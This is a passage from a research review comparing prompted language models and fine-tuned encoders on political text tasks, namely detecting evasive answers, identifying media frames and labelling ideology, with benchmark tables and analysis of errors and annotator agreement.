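| Llama 70B, few-shot | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| Best fine-tuned encoder | 0.53 (RoBERTa-base) | 0.55 (XLNet-base) |
| Llama 70B, fine-tuned | 0.68 | 0.68 |

The "evasion" column almost certainly shows scores for predicting the three clarity levels, not the nine evasion labels. In the 2024 paper, a model predicts clarity either by choosing a level directly or by choosing an evasion label, which a program then converts to a level. The paper calls the second method "evasion-based clarity" and reports that it helped ChatGPT, which fits the rise from 0.41 to 0.48. The figures would also be implausibly high for the nine labels, since GPT-5.2, a far more capable model, averaged only 0.36 on them in Sage and Greco's test.

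These early prompted scores were poor. *Prompt-Based Clarity Evaluation and Topic Detection in Political Question Answering* (2026) reports similar results for GPT-3.5 on a cleaned version of the data. GPT-3.5's accuracy was 0.56, its F1 scores for the three levels averaged 0.49, and it identified only 27 percent of the clear non-replies.

### Results of the 2026 competition

The final test had 237 new answers. Forty-one teams appear on the leaderboard for clarity and 33 on the one for evasion.

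| System | Clarity | Evasion |
|---|---|---|
| Winner (TeleAI, prompted) | 0.89 | 0.68 |
| Second place | 0.85 | 0.61 |
| Best system using only encoders | 0.81 | 0.50 |
| Most encoder systems | about 0.75 | below 0.50 |
| Sage and Greco's GPT-5.2 | 0.74 | 0.50 |

Thomas and colleagues' competition report gives the top clarity score as 0.85 in one passage, but the abstract, the leaderboard and two of the teams' papers give it as 0.89. The teams in second and third place scored 0.85.

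All the leading clarity systems, with scores from 0.82 to 0.89, relied on generative models. Most used prompts with solved examples and written reasoning, and none of the top-ranked systems used plain zero-shot prompts. The test had 237 items, so the margin of error at these scores is about 0.05 or more either way. The order of the top seven teams could easily change on another test, but the winner's lead of 0.14 over a typical encoder is too large to be chance.

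The organisers first compared these results with a baseline of 0.68 for both tasks. They concluded that 30 teams had equalled or beaten it on clarity and that only the winner had matched it on evasion. But if the evasion baseline was really a clarity score, the evasion comparison is not meaningful, because clarity is an easier task with three labels.

Tan and Thien report that the final version of the organisers' paper revised the baselines to 0.82 for clarity and 0.57 for evasion. Only six teams beat the revised baseline for clarity, and seven beat the one for evasion. Tan and Thien don't say which system produced the revised scores. If it is still the fine-tuned Llama 70B, a fine-tuned model from 2024 beat most of the 2026 entries. In that case, the competition shows that good prompting beats encoders, but not that it beats fine-tuning in general.

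### How the leading systems work

TeleAI's system predicts the evasion label in stages and derives clarity from it:

1. The model decides whether the president declined to answer, claimed ignorance, asked for clarification or did none of these, and states how confident it is.
2. If it chose one of the three non-replies with low or medium confidence, it chooses again from all nine labels. The program assembles a prompt for this case, with definitions, advice on similar labels and solved borderline examples.
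3. If it chose "none of these", a similar prompt has it pick one of the other six labels.
4. The program converts the label into a clarity level.

AsymVerify, which came second, has GPT-5.2 choose the clarity level directly and then re-check any choice it is unsure of. The second prompt tells it to look for ambiguity if it first chose clear reply or clear non-reply, and for a direct answer if it chose ambivalent.

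Tzouvaras and colleagues, who came third, have Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Flash label each answer five times. Grok gets one vote for each of its five labels, and Gemini gets four votes for the clarity level it chose most often. The total for a clarity level *c* is

V(c) = g(c) + 4 · [Gemini chose c]

where g(c) is the number of Grok's labels that belong to *c*, and the bracket equals 1 if the statement in it is true and 0 otherwise. The system then applies a rule for uncertain cases. If Grok's five labels differ and Gemini's response is not among the shortest quarter, Gemini's four votes go to Ambivalent.

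Suppose Grok chooses Explicit three times and General twice, and Gemini chooses Explicit. Clear Reply wins by 7 votes to 2. If Gemini's response was long, its four votes move to Ambivalent, which then wins by 6 to 3.

Most of the system's score comes from the models rather than this procedure. On the final test, Grok alone scored 0.826 and the two models voting together scored 0.812. The rule raised the voting score to 0.851 by correcting eight more answers than it made wrong. On both tests, 81 percent of the answers that triggered the rule were ambivalent, so the rule largely amounts to choosing the most common level when the models are uncertain. A version with two open models, Gemma 4 and Kimi K2.6, scored 0.836, of which the rule contributed only 0.005.

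Having the models debate did not help either. The team had Grok and Gemini review each other's reasoning on the 50 public test items where they disagreed. This changed 16 answers, eight from wrong to right and eight from right to wrong.

These systems leave the models' weights unchanged, but their designers still used labelled data. *Rasende Rakete at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (Elbeltagui, Knittel and colleagues, 2026) describes how the fourth-placed team repeatedly revised its prompt after diagnosing errors on specific items. Other teams took solved examples from the training set or used the public test to choose between prompts. The second-placed evasion system combined the two approaches by having RoBERTa-large list the five most likely labels and Kimi-K2 choose among them.

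### What examples and extended reasoning add

Tan and Thien compared prompts more systematically than most teams. They tested DeepSeek-V3.2 and Grok 4 Fast with extended reasoning on or off, with nine solved examples or none, and with the labels in a flat list or grouped under the clarity levels. The table gives clarity scores on the 308 public items.

| Model | Extended reasoning | No examples, flat | No examples, grouped | Nine examples, flat | Nine examples, grouped |
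|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Off | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | On | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Grok 4 Fast | Off | 0.67 | 0.49 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| Grok 4 Fast | On | 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.76 | 0.80 |

Extended reasoning improved the score in all eight comparisons, by an average of 0.05 for DeepSeek and 0.11 for Grok. It also improved all eight evasion scores. Every prompt for these two models already required a short written analysis before the label, so the gains show what longer reasoning adds to ordinary chain-of-thought. Tan and Thien asked for a label without analysis only from the Qwen3 models they had fine-tuned.

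Examples raised the score by 0.20 on average when the labels were grouped, but with a flat list they helped DeepSeek and not Grok. One possible reason is that the grouped prompt prints the clarity levels as headings, and a model with no example to follow may return a heading instead of one of the nine labels. Tan and Thien don't report how often this happened with DeepSeek or Grok. In one of their tests of a fine-tuned Qwen3-32B, though, 117 of 308 responses contained no usable label, and the program counted them all as Explicit.

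Without examples, Grok with extended reasoning and a flat list scored 0.513 on evasion, almost the same as the best prompt, which included examples and scored 0.515 (95 percent interval 0.44 to 0.57). So a zero-shot prompt can be competitive if it defines the labels and the model reasons at length, even though no plain zero-shot prompt reached the top ranks.

Turk, Miquet-Westphal and Kosseim (2026) found in *CLaC at SemEval-2026 Task 6* that prompts with 27 examples did best on average across seven models. They also tried a prompt that told the model to reason step by step but keep the steps hidden. A model without a separate reasoning mode can't do this, because it has nowhere to write the steps.

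Their largest improvement came from changing the prompt's definitions to describe the evasion labels under each clarity level, which raised GPT-5's score from 0.644 to 0.715. The researchers credit the added detail, but the change also corrected a mistake. The earlier prompt classed an answer that "ignores the question" as a clear non-reply, but under the labelling scheme such an answer is Dodging and therefore ambivalent.

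That mistake could lower a model's score considerably. Tan and Thien count about 54 Dodging items and 23 clear non-replies among the 308 public items. A model that followed the earlier prompt exactly and made no other errors would label all 77 as clear non-replies. Its F1 would be 1.00 for clear replies, 0.85 for ambivalent answers and 0.46 for clear non-replies, an average of 0.77.

Definitions may also explain why predicting the evasion label first seems to help. Thomas and colleagues conclude from the competition that clarity is easier to judge through the finer labels, but a prompt that asks for an evasion label normally has to define all nine, and those definitions show the model how to classify an evasive answer. Encoders learn this from the training labels whichever way they predict clarity, and Sage and Greco's RoBERTa-large scored almost the same predicting clarity directly (0.658)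 as it did predicting it from evasion labels (0.661). AsymVerify also reached 0.85 without predicting evasion labels first. This explanation is incomplete, because some fine-tuned Llama models in the 2024 study did benefit from the finer labels. A direct test would give a prompted model all nine definitions and vary only which label it returns.

It is also unclear how closely a model's written reasoning determines its answer. Tzouvaras and colleagues compared the label suggested by each model's written steps with the model's final label. Grok was right 71 percent of the time when the two differed and 65 percent when they matched. For Gemini, the figures were 73 and 64 percent. The team believes that when the labels differed, deeper deliberation had corrected a first impression. If so, the written steps leave out that deliberation and are a poor guide to why the model chose its answer.

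### Prompted models and encoders on the same answers

Sage and Greco's comparison seems to show that an encoder can match a strong prompted model. RoBERTa-large beat GPT-5.2 on the public test and lost to it on the hidden test, both times by less than the margin of error. RoBERTa-large's score had a standard deviation of 0.022 across training runs, and its hidden-test score came from a vote among five copies rather than the average of three single runs.

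Both systems did better on the hidden test, GPT-5.2 by 0.11 and RoBERTa-large by 0.06. Sage and Greco suggest that a different mix of answers contributed. The hidden test's more lenient scoring, which accepted either annotator's label, may also have helped.

Other teams' results on the same 308 public items suggest that GPT-5.2's score says more about the prompt than about the model.

| Model | Team | Method | Clarity |
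|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | Sage and Greco | Zero-shot, several answers per request | 0.338 |
| Qwen3-30B | Turk and colleagues | 27 examples | 0.581 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Sage and Greco | Zero-shot, several answers per request | 0.532 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Turk and colleagues | 27 examples | 0.625 |
| GPT-5.2 | Sage and Greco | Zero-shot, several answers per request | 0.626 |
| GPT-5 | Turk and colleagues | 27 examples, corrected definitions | 0.715 |
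| Grok 4.1 Fast | Tzouvaras and colleagues | Definitions, written steps, five attempts | 0.784 |
| RoBERTa-large | Sage and Greco | Fine-tuned | 0.661 |
| Eight encoders | Turk and colleagues | Fine-tuned, majority vote | 0.705 |

Four of the six open models that Sage and Greco tested scored between 0.337 and 0.354, hardly better than random guessing. They include gpt-oss-120b, which is much larger than Llama 3.3 70B. These models probably learned something from a prompt with definitions and short examples, especially since a Qwen3 model of similar size scored 0.58 for another team. Sage and Greco's prompt had the models label several answers at once and return only a list of labels. A model that skipped an item or got the order wrong would have lost points on answers it had understood, and one that normally writes out its reasoning could not do so in its reply.

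The scores from Turk and from Tzouvaras may be slightly inflated, since both teams used these 308 items to choose their methods. But their final systems did at least as well on the hidden test, so this can't explain much of the gap. Turk and colleagues compared the two approaches more evenly than Sage and Greco, because they put considerable effort into both. Their best three prompted models scored 0.781 in a majority vote, compared with 0.705 for the eight encoders. The prompted models found 20 of the 23 clear non-replies, and the encoders found 16.

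Adding the interviewer's whole turn as context, which may contain several questions, raised the prompted models' average score by 0.047 and lowered the encoders' by 0.024. Encoders cut off long inputs, but a version that accepts longer texts scored only 0.643, so length may not be the only problem.

### Errors that people would not make

Tzouvaras and colleagues' full system got 83 percent of the public items right. It was wrong on 25 of the 224 items where all three annotators agreed, and on 27 of the 82 where they split two to one. On the remaining two items, each annotator chose a different level.

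These figures allow a rough comparison with people. Two annotators picked at random agree on

(224 + 82/3) / 308 = 0.82

of the items. The system agrees with a randomly picked annotator on between 0.77 and 0.80, depending on how many of its errors match the minority's label. So it agrees with the annotators slightly less than they agree with one another, and the gap is about the size of the sampling error. The 25 errors on unanimous items are the best evidence that it still misreads some answers. None of its 53 errors confused a clear reply with a clear non-reply, a distinction on which people also rarely disagree.

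The nine labels show a larger weakness. These are the F1 scores of Tan and Thien's best system, Grok 4 Fast with examples and extended reasoning:

| Evasion label | F1 |
|---|---|
| Clarification | 1.00 |
| Claims ignorance | 0.82 |
| Explicit | 0.73 |
| Declining to answer | 0.72 |
| General | 0.32 |
| Deflection | 0.31 |
| Implicit | 0.31 |
| Dodging | 0.30 |
| Partial | 0.13 |

Grok recognises when presidents say openly that they won't or can't answer, but it does badly on labels that depend on what an answer implies. Some low scores come from disputed labels, and the Partial label has only six items. However, Grok also found only 10 of the 54 dodges.

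Grok's errors on implicit answers are not necessarily failures of inference. It labelled 42 percent of them Explicit, and may well have inferred the president's implied reply but classified it as stated. Finding a reply where the annotators saw none is a more worrying error for detecting evasion. When Grok misclassified a dodge, it chose Implicit 26 percent of the time.

Tan and Thien give an example of this. Asked whether budget pressures might compromise American plans for a region, an official spoke of being deeply concerned about Europe, spending time in Asia and valuing the alliance. The annotators considered this too vague to be an answer and labelled it General. Grok chose Implicit, reasoning that the official had implied a lack of concern by calling the region a priority. A cooperative listener might infer the same, as a politician who gives such an answer presumably hopes.

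Missing background knowledge can cause the reverse error, where a model mistakes a real answer for an evasive one. In an invented example from Thomas and colleagues' 2024 paper, a journalist asks whether the Federal Reserve made the right move, and a president replies that Bernanke is doing a great job. A model that doesn't know Ben Bernanke chaired the Federal Reserve will treat this reply as evasive. All the models they tested did better on items without people's names. The largest gain, 0.20, was for a small model.

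Sage and Greco replaced names with placeholders, which slightly lowered RoBERTa-base's score, from 0.585 to between 0.566 and 0.570. This doesn't show whether the model lacked knowledge about the people named or the ability to use it, because a placeholder hides the name without supplying the missing fact. Adding "Bernanke chairs the Federal Reserve" to the prompt would show which.

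## Testing whether a model can identify a frame

A politician who dodges a question leaves out what the journalist asked for. A reporter can include every relevant fact and still influence readers by choosing which facts to put first. Here are two invented reports on the closure of a centre for asylum seekers:

- "Taxpayers will save 9 million euros a year when the government closes the Harbour Street centre in March. Its 400 residents, including 60 schoolchildren, will move to other towns."
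- "Sixty schoolchildren will have to move to other towns in March, when the government closes the Harbour Street centre, home to 400 people. The closure will save 9 million euros a year."

Both reports give the same facts on the same topic, but one frames the closure in terms of economics and the other in terms of the residents' quality of life. Sentiment doesn't determine the frame either. A shopkeeper who complains that the town will lose 400 customers opposes the closure on economic grounds, while a minister who promises the children better homes supports it on quality-of-life grounds.

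Researchers call this *emphasis framing*. In *equivalency framing*, the writer states one fact in two ways, for example that quitting smoking lengthens life or that continuing to smoke shortens it. Most tests of language models concern emphasis framing.

### Turning frames into labels

The best-known general list of frames is the Policy Frames Codebook, which has 15 categories, including economic, morality, fairness and equality, security and defence, and "other". Annotators applied it to American news on six issues to build the Media Frames Corpus. A general list lets researchers compare issues, but it can hide what people disagree about. *Generalizability of Media Frames* (Daffara, Dattawad et al., 2025) cites an earlier finding that, in social media posts about immigration, the "cultural identity" frame was only slightly more common in liberal posts than in conservative ones. Splitting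 that frame into immigrants as a source of diversity and immigrants as a threat to national cohesion clearly separated liberal from conservative posts.

Issue-specific frames are more precise but don't transfer to other issues. In *Computational frame analysis revisited*, Kunjar, Smith and colleagues (2025) derived seven frames from American coverage of the 2022 mpox epidemic. One covers failures by public health authorities, and another covers racial disparities and whether the name "monkeypox" is racist.

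Other schemes classify rhetorical devices that writers can use on any issue. *Uncovering Temporal Framing in the News* (Mahmoud, Solopova and colleagues, 2026) defines eight frames, each a way of using time to persuade, such as nostalgia or urgency. A sentence that describes inflation as rising for years because of failed policy has such a frame, while one reporting that inflation rose by 2 percent in 2024 does not.

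Analysts can also describe frames in their own words instead of choosing from a list. Kunjar and colleagues had a language model do this for the mpox articles. It produced 11 frames, which matched five of the seven that people had found. However, frames with similar names could differ in meaning. The model's "Global health cooperation" was about obstacles to health care access, while the human coders' "Global relations" also covered calls to put national interests first. When one model labelled articles with both codebooks, the two sets of labels differed.

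### How far coders agree

| Scheme | What coders decided | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 15 general frames | Main frame of each of 300 Brazilian articles | 0.78 after discussion |
| 7 mpox frames | Whether each frame occurs in each of 100 articles | 0.57 before discussion, 0.84 after |
| 8 temporal frames | Whether each frame occurs in a sentence | 0.49 in English, 0.59 in German |

The mpox figures are Cohen's kappa, and the others are Krippendorff's alpha. Discussion between annotators seems to affect agreement at least as much as the type of list does. Agreement on the general frames never exceeded 0.70 on the original American corpus, where new annotators joined in each round. High agreement after discussion shows that two people can learn to apply a scheme in the same way, but a newcomer might still see a different frame. Free descriptions have no comparable figure, because someone must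 first decide which descriptions mean the same thing.

### Prompted models and encoders on the same labels

Daffara and colleagues fine-tuned two encoders on 21,751 articles from the American corpus. Their zero-shot prompts contained the article, the task and a nine-page version of the annotation guidelines. The table shows accuracy.

| Model | Method | American articles (6,214) | Brazilian articles (300) |
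|---|---|---|---|
| Always the most common frame | None | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| XLM-RoBERTa | Fine-tuned | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Multilingual E5 | Fine-tuned | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Zero-shot | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| GPT-4o | Zero-shot | 0.46 | 0.59 |

On American news, the encoders clearly outperformed the zero-shot models. On Brazilian news, GPT-4o led E5 by 0.03 in accuracy, well within the margin of error, and both had an F1 of 0.50. These results give little support to the researchers' conclusion that zero-shot models do better on the Brazilian articles. GPT-4o's higher accuracy on Brazilian news may also reflect more lenient scoring, since an answer counted as correct if it matched either annotator.

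Kunjar and colleagues got a different ranking on their 100 mpox articles. The scores are averages over the seven frames.

| Model or coder | Articles used for training | Kappa | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 240 | 0.41 | 0.58 |
| DeBERTa | 240 | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, zero-shot | 0 | 0.46 | 0.59 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned | 400 | 0.48 | 0.61 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, zero-shot | 0 | 0.52 | 0.65 |
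| Claude Sonnet 4, zero-shot | 0 | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| Human coders, before discussion | – | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| Human coders, after discussion | – | 0.84 | 0.87 |

The most likely reason for the difference is the amount of training data. These encoders were trained on 240 articles, about a ninetieth of what Daffara and colleagues used. DeBERTa still did best on the two most common frames, for which it had the most examples. Mahmoud and colleagues also found that trained models did substantially better than zero-shot ones on temporal frames.

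Accuracy would have been misleading on the mpox test. The average frame occurs in 20 percent of the articles, so a program that never finds a frame would be right 80 percent of the time. GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy was also 80 percent, although its kappa shows that it did recognise frames. Both GPT-OSS-20B and Llama lost accuracy by finding too many frames.

The researchers concluded that people consistently outperform the models, but that conclusion depends on the second round of coding. The gold labels are one coder's answers after discussing the articles with the other, so the 0.84 measures the coders' agreement after that discussion. Claude's 0.63 is slightly above their agreement before it. The coders were also told to label only frames that were explicitly present and to ignore connotations, so a high score is weak evidence that a model can recognise an implied frame.

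Earlier tests of ChatGPT had equally mixed results. Kunjar and colleagues cite one test in which GPT-3.5 beat crowd workers, though its accuracy ranged from 30 to 80 percent across datasets, and another in which it classified 43 percent of television transcripts correctly. On headlines about gun violence, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had F1 scores of at most 0.6 to 0.7, and smaller fine-tuned models often did better.

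### Rhetorical tactics in polarised posts

Evidence from a related task is mixed, though one comparison seems to favour prompted models strongly. In *POLAR* (Naseem, Geislinger and colleagues, 2025), people labelled online posts for six tactics: stereotyping, vilification, dehumanisation, extreme language, lack of empathy and invalidation (denying a group's identity or existence). On the English posts, zero-shot models had macro-F1 scores of 0.61 to 0.68, while fine-tuned encoders had 0.42 to 0.49. But the best English system in the 2026 competition on these labels scored only 0.51, according to *SemEval-2026 Task 9* (Naseem, Geislinger and colleagues, 2026).

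The two sets of scores probably use different formulas. LaBSE, the competition's baseline encoder, has the same English score in both papers (0.466), which suggests that the encoder scores use the competition's formula. The prompted scores may also include the F1 for "tactic absent", which is easy to get right. Every tactic is rare in the Hausa posts, so a program that never finds one would score 0 if only "present" counts and about 0.49 if "absent" counts too. On Hausa, the encoders scored 0.16 to 0.22, and the prompted models scored 0.43 to 0.51, which is close to 0.49.

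If this is right, the English figures show no clear advantage for prompting. GPT-OSS-120B had the best prompted score, 0.68. If its F1 for "absent" was about 0.88, its F1 for "present" would be

2 · 0.68 − 0.88 = 0.48

which is about the same as the best encoder's.

### Classifying and generating slanted news

A model might also recognise framing without being able to produce it, or the reverse. *Left, Right, or Center?* (Kennedy, Parker and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on both tasks, using labels for political leaning instead of frames. For classification, the models read the headline and text of 12,000 articles, divided equally between left, centre and right. Every model received the same few-shot prompt.

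Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, with a macro-F1 of 0.46 and an accuracy of 0.48, followed by GPT-5 (0.45 and 0.475). Random guessing would score 0.33 on both measures, and Ministral 3 14B was only slightly more accurate. Most models, including all the commercial ones, chose "centre" too often. Llama 3.1 8B instead tended to place articles too far to the right.

In the generation test, the models summarised 1,000 other articles under instructions to be faithful, centrist, left-leaning or right-leaning. Gemini 3 Pro then classified the leaning of each summary. When Grok 4 was instructed to lean left, 95 percent of its summaries were classified as left-leaning, and when it was instructed to lean right, 83 percent were classified as right-leaning. The corresponding figures were 85 and 61 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 12 and 7 percent for Qwen 3 14B. Most of the summaries that didn't lean as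 instructed were classified as centrist.

The researchers suggest that safety training makes models cautious, but they did not test this. The judge, Gemini 3 Pro, may explain part of the result. It had a macro-F1 of only 0.43 on the real articles and overused "centre", so it may have missed a slant in some summaries it labelled centrist. The labels also do not show whether a model created a slant by changing the frame or by keeping the frame and adding an opinion.

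### Why results differ between concepts

Recognising a text's topic is easier than recognising the writer's stance on it. *Gaging LLMs' strengths and weaknesses in political content analysis* (Puschmann and Meyer, 2026) compared three large models with two smaller ones on German news. A small fine-tuned encoder judged whether a text was political with an accuracy of 0.91, and GPT-4o with 0.89. Both scored 0.88 on whether a text was about a given issue, such as inflation. Claude Sonnet 3.7 scored 0.76 on stance, and the encoder scored 0.62.

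Human agreement also fell, from 0.80 or more on the first two tasks to between 0.54 and 0.62 on stance. The models' scores dropped partly because the researchers removed texts that coders disagreed on from the first two tasks but kept them for stance. The stance test had only 264 paragraphs. If the encoder was trained on four fifths of them, the same share as in the first task, its score is based on about 53 paragraphs.

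Puschmann and Meyer did not test frames, but the results from the American corpus show that an encoder with enough labelled examples can outperform large models at identifying them. This might be surprising, since a frame, like stance, depends on how a writer treats a topic, and large models do better on stance.

### Typical errors

A model can mistake a passage's topic for its frame. In *Listening Between the Lines* (2025), a study of podcasts, a model labelled a passage "Security" because it contained words such as "war birds", although the speaker was describing an enjoyable flight in a wartime aircraft. For other passages, the model chose "Legal" and cited words such as "court" that did not appear in them.

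People make this mistake too. A Portuguese annotator in Daffara and colleagues' study thought *bolsas* in a Brazilian headline meant the stock exchange and chose "Economic". The article was about scholarships, and her Brazilian colleague labelled it as policy.

Some of the general frames even require coders to label texts by topic. Under the guidelines Daffara and colleagues used, all terrorist attacks count as security, and any mention of refugees counts as health and safety. A model can get these labels right without identifying what the writer emphasises. Test texts can also name the frame they are meant to evoke. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Socio-Political Frames in Language Models* (2025), many of the stories meant to evoke the frame of a strict or a nurturing parent contained the word "strict" or "nurturing".

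Whether a model is wrong to read emotion as framing depends on the codebook. In *Clash of the models* (2026), emotive language is a criterion for the human-interest frame, while Kunjar and colleagues' frame of the same name requires personal stories. An angry editorial about hospital budgets that mentions no individual could therefore have the frame under the first codebook but not the second. A model that treats strong language as a frame will also produce many false positives, since most text may have no frame. In *Clash of the models*, 68 percent of 2,959 paragraphs had none.

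A political news article can contain several frames, and a model that named one of them could still be marked wrong in the test by Daffara and colleagues. Their annotators recorded every frame in an article as well as the main one, but the prompt allowed the models only one answer, and only the main frame counted as correct. Daffara and colleagues give the example of a Brazilian headline announcing 18 billion reais in family benefits for young children, which concerns both fairness and quality of life, two frames that the annotators often confused.

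Mahmoud and colleagues avoid this by allowing any combination of their eight frames, which gives 2⁸ = 256 possible answers for each sentence. "Shoplifting was not a way of life before lockdowns" has three frames: nostalgia, reference to a past event, and contrast between then and now. But people seldom choose exactly the same combination. On framed sentences, the overlap between annotators' choices (F1) was only 0.40 in English and 0.44 in German.

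### What a codebook in the prompt changes

A codebook defines each label and settles borderline cases. The prompts in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) have rules for inclusion, exclusion and tricky cases. Such rules matter most where a sensible reader couldn't guess the convention. For example, Mahmoud and colleagues exclude quoted speech because their annotators disagreed about whether the author or the person quoted was doing the persuading, but Puschmann and Meyer's stance prompt counts positions expressed by people the text quotes.

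A codebook can't make up for vague categories. Daffara and colleagues found that GPT-4o was less accurate on frames that the American corpus's annotators had disagreed about, although it had not been trained on their labels. They attribute this to unclear definitions, which would mislead both people and models. More elaborate prompting may not help much either. When Kunjar and colleagues broke each frame into simpler questions, the gain was too small to justify the effort.

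Models may also ignore the definitions and rely on what a label's name normally means. The podcast study found that definitions did not always override the associations of particular words. *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* (2026) tests for this on sentences from party manifestos by giving every codebook entry a different label. If "Morality" now stands for costs and benefits, a model that follows the codebook should label a sentence about tax revenue "Morality", while one that relies on the label's name will choose "Economic".

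A model can also score poorly on such a test because the prompt partly contradicts itself. *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* (2026) renamed the entries in a similar test on political events but left the old names in some of the definitions.

Asking the model to justify its choice from the definitions makes errors easier to find. In *Framing Migration News with LLMs*, Alonso del Barrio, Wen and Gatica-Perez (2026) had Llama 3 8B work through fixed steps before choosing one of 14 general frames, and it did better than with zero-shot or few-shot prompts. Ten annotators rated its reasoning for ten texts at 4.1 out of 5 on average, and often found it sensible even when they had chosen a different frame. A convincing justification is therefore weak evidence that the label is right, and it can sway the people checking the label. The annotators chose their own frames before seeing the model's,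 so their first answers were independent.

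## Testing whether a model can place a text on the political spectrum

A writer who discusses a hospital closure in terms of cost may be on the left or the right. Researchers test whether a model can tell which in two ways. In *labelling*, the model gives a single text an ideology label, which is either correct or wrong. In *scaling*, it estimates a position on a continuous line, such as from 0 (extremely left) to 100 (extremely right). Researchers usually average many of these estimates to place a party or a politician.

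Placing texts on a scale is easy to confuse with labelling them, but the results differ widely. Scaling studies report correlations above 0.9 with human judgements, while the same models may mislabel a third to a half of news articles.

### Labelling articles and videos

Haroon, Wojcieszak and Chhabra (2025), in *Whose Side Are You On?*, had GPT-4o and two smaller models label American news articles and YouTube videos as liberal, neutral or conservative. The gold labels came from three sources:

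- Ad Fontes, which rates media bias, had at least three experts from across the political spectrum score each article from −42 (left) to +42 (right). The researchers counted scores between −14 and +14 as neutral.
- AllSides, another rating organisation, combines blind surveys with expert and independent reviews.
- For the videos, an earlier study had estimated a slant from the politics of the Twitter users who shared them.

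The table shows accuracy in percent on 1,000 videos, 1,000 Ad Fontes articles and 1,300 AllSides articles.

| Model | Input | YouTube | Ad Fontes | AllSides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | Title | 57 | 35 | 52 |
| GPT-4o, zero-shot | Title | 64 | 69 | 50 |
| GPT-4o, 12 examples | Title | 69 | 74 | 55 |
| GPT-4o, zero-shot | Name of outlet or channel | 63 | 80 | 88 |
| GPT-4o, zero-shot | Title and name | 64 | 78 | 74 |
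| GPT-4o, 12 examples | Title and name | 74 | 87 | 87 |

With titles alone, GPT-4o was 34 points ahead of RoBERTa on Ad Fontes and two points behind on AllSides. The two-point gap is within the margin of error. The 34-point gap is suspicious because RoBERTa scored 35 percent (38 in one passage of the paper), about what random guessing would score on a test set with equal numbers of each label, despite training on more than 33,000 articles. If most of those articles were neutral, RoBERTa may have learned to answer "neutral" almost every time. The Ad Fontes comparison is therefore weak evidence about what a well-trained encoder could do.

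Chain-of-thought prompting did not help GPT-4o, which classified 62 percent of the videos correctly with step-by-step reasoning and 64 percent without it. Giving a model more of an article may not help much either. In the test by Kennedy and colleagues, where models saw both the headline and the text, the best model labelled only 48 percent of articles correctly.

### What examples and the outlet's name add

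For each new title, a program chose four examples from each label, 12 in all, out of thousands of labelled titles, so that together they covered as much of the new title's content as possible. For a title about a banned COVID-19 video that Donald Trump had tweeted, for instance, it chose others about Trump, Twitter and the pandemic. These examples raised GPT-4o's accuracy by five points on all three datasets. A pool of only 500 labelled titles worked almost as well. The choice of examples mattered, at least for Mistral 7B, one of the smaller models. Eight random examples lowered its accuracy on videos from 61 to 52 percent, while eight selected ones left it at 61.

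The outlet's name made a much larger difference. On AllSides, GPT-4o classified 88 percent of articles correctly from the name alone. Adding the headline lowered this to 74 percent, and adding 12 examples raised it to 87. The examples may have led the model to rely more on the outlet's name than on the headline, since they added 13 points when the prompt included the name and only five when it did not.

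Haroon and colleagues observed that an AllSides article nearly always has the same label as its outlet. This makes GPT-4o's score of 50 percent on titles look less like a failure. The prompt included the rule "Titles with no ideological content are classified as neutral". A model that follows this rule will label a bland headline from a conservative outlet neutral, although the gold label is probably "conservative".

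To test the effect of a misleading outlet name, the researchers used two small sets of articles and videos whose label differed from their outlet's. GPT-4o correctly labelled 45 percent of 21 liberal or neutral videos from conservative channels when given only the title, but none when also given the channel's name. On 38 neutral or conservative Ad Fontes articles from liberal outlets, however, accuracy was higher with the outlet's name and the title (70 percent) than with the title alone (58 percent).

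The AllSides test set has 98 articles labelled neutral or conservative from outlets the researchers listed as liberal, and GPT-4o got all 98 right from only the outlet's name. This would be very unlikely if the labels reflected the individual articles. The labels more likely follow older ratings of the outlets, from when AllSides placed some of them in the centre.

Knowing the outlet can also lead a model to assign an ideology to apolitical content. GPT-4o labelled a video called "The yule log Christmas tradition" neutral, then changed its answer to conservative when told that it came from Fox News.

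### Labelling sentences from manifestos

Sentences from party manifestos avoid the problem with outlets because people have labelled each one. In *Comparative Insights from 12 Machine Learning Models in Extracting Economic Ideology*, Ncib (2025) used sentences on economic policy from 18 manifestos that three British parties wrote for the six elections from 1987 to 2010. Experts and crowd workers had scored the sentences for an earlier study. For each group, Ncib used the most common answer (left-wing, neutral or right-wing) as a sentence's gold label and dropped ties.

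Ncib also turned each model's labels into a position for every manifesto, using the number of sentences labelled right-wing (R) and left-wing (L):

position = log((R + 0.5) / (L + 0.5))

The last column of the table shows how these positions correlate with the experts' average scores. The other columns show F1 for individual sentences, also measured against the experts.

| Model | Method | Left | Neutral | Right | Correlation, 18 manifestos |
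|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Zero-shot | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.97 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | Zero-shot | 0.68 | 0.41 | 0.63 | 0.90 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | Three examples | 0.68 | 0.46 | 0.64 | 0.91 |
| POLITICS | Fine-tuned | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| RoBERTa | Fine-tuned | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.76 |
| DistilBART | Encoder-based, zero-shot | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.61 |
| Political DEBATE | Encoder-based, zero-shot | 0.00 | 0.57 | 0.12 | −0.77 |

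GPT-4o achieved a moderate macro-F1 of 0.66 on individual sentences, but the manifesto positions derived from those same answers almost exactly matched the experts' placements. The prompted models also did better than the fine-tuned encoders, which were trained on only 1,000 sentences. POLITICS, a version of RoBERTa adapted to political text, did even worse on House of Commons speeches than on manifestos, with an F1 of only 0.26 for right-wing sentences in a sample of 900 sentences.

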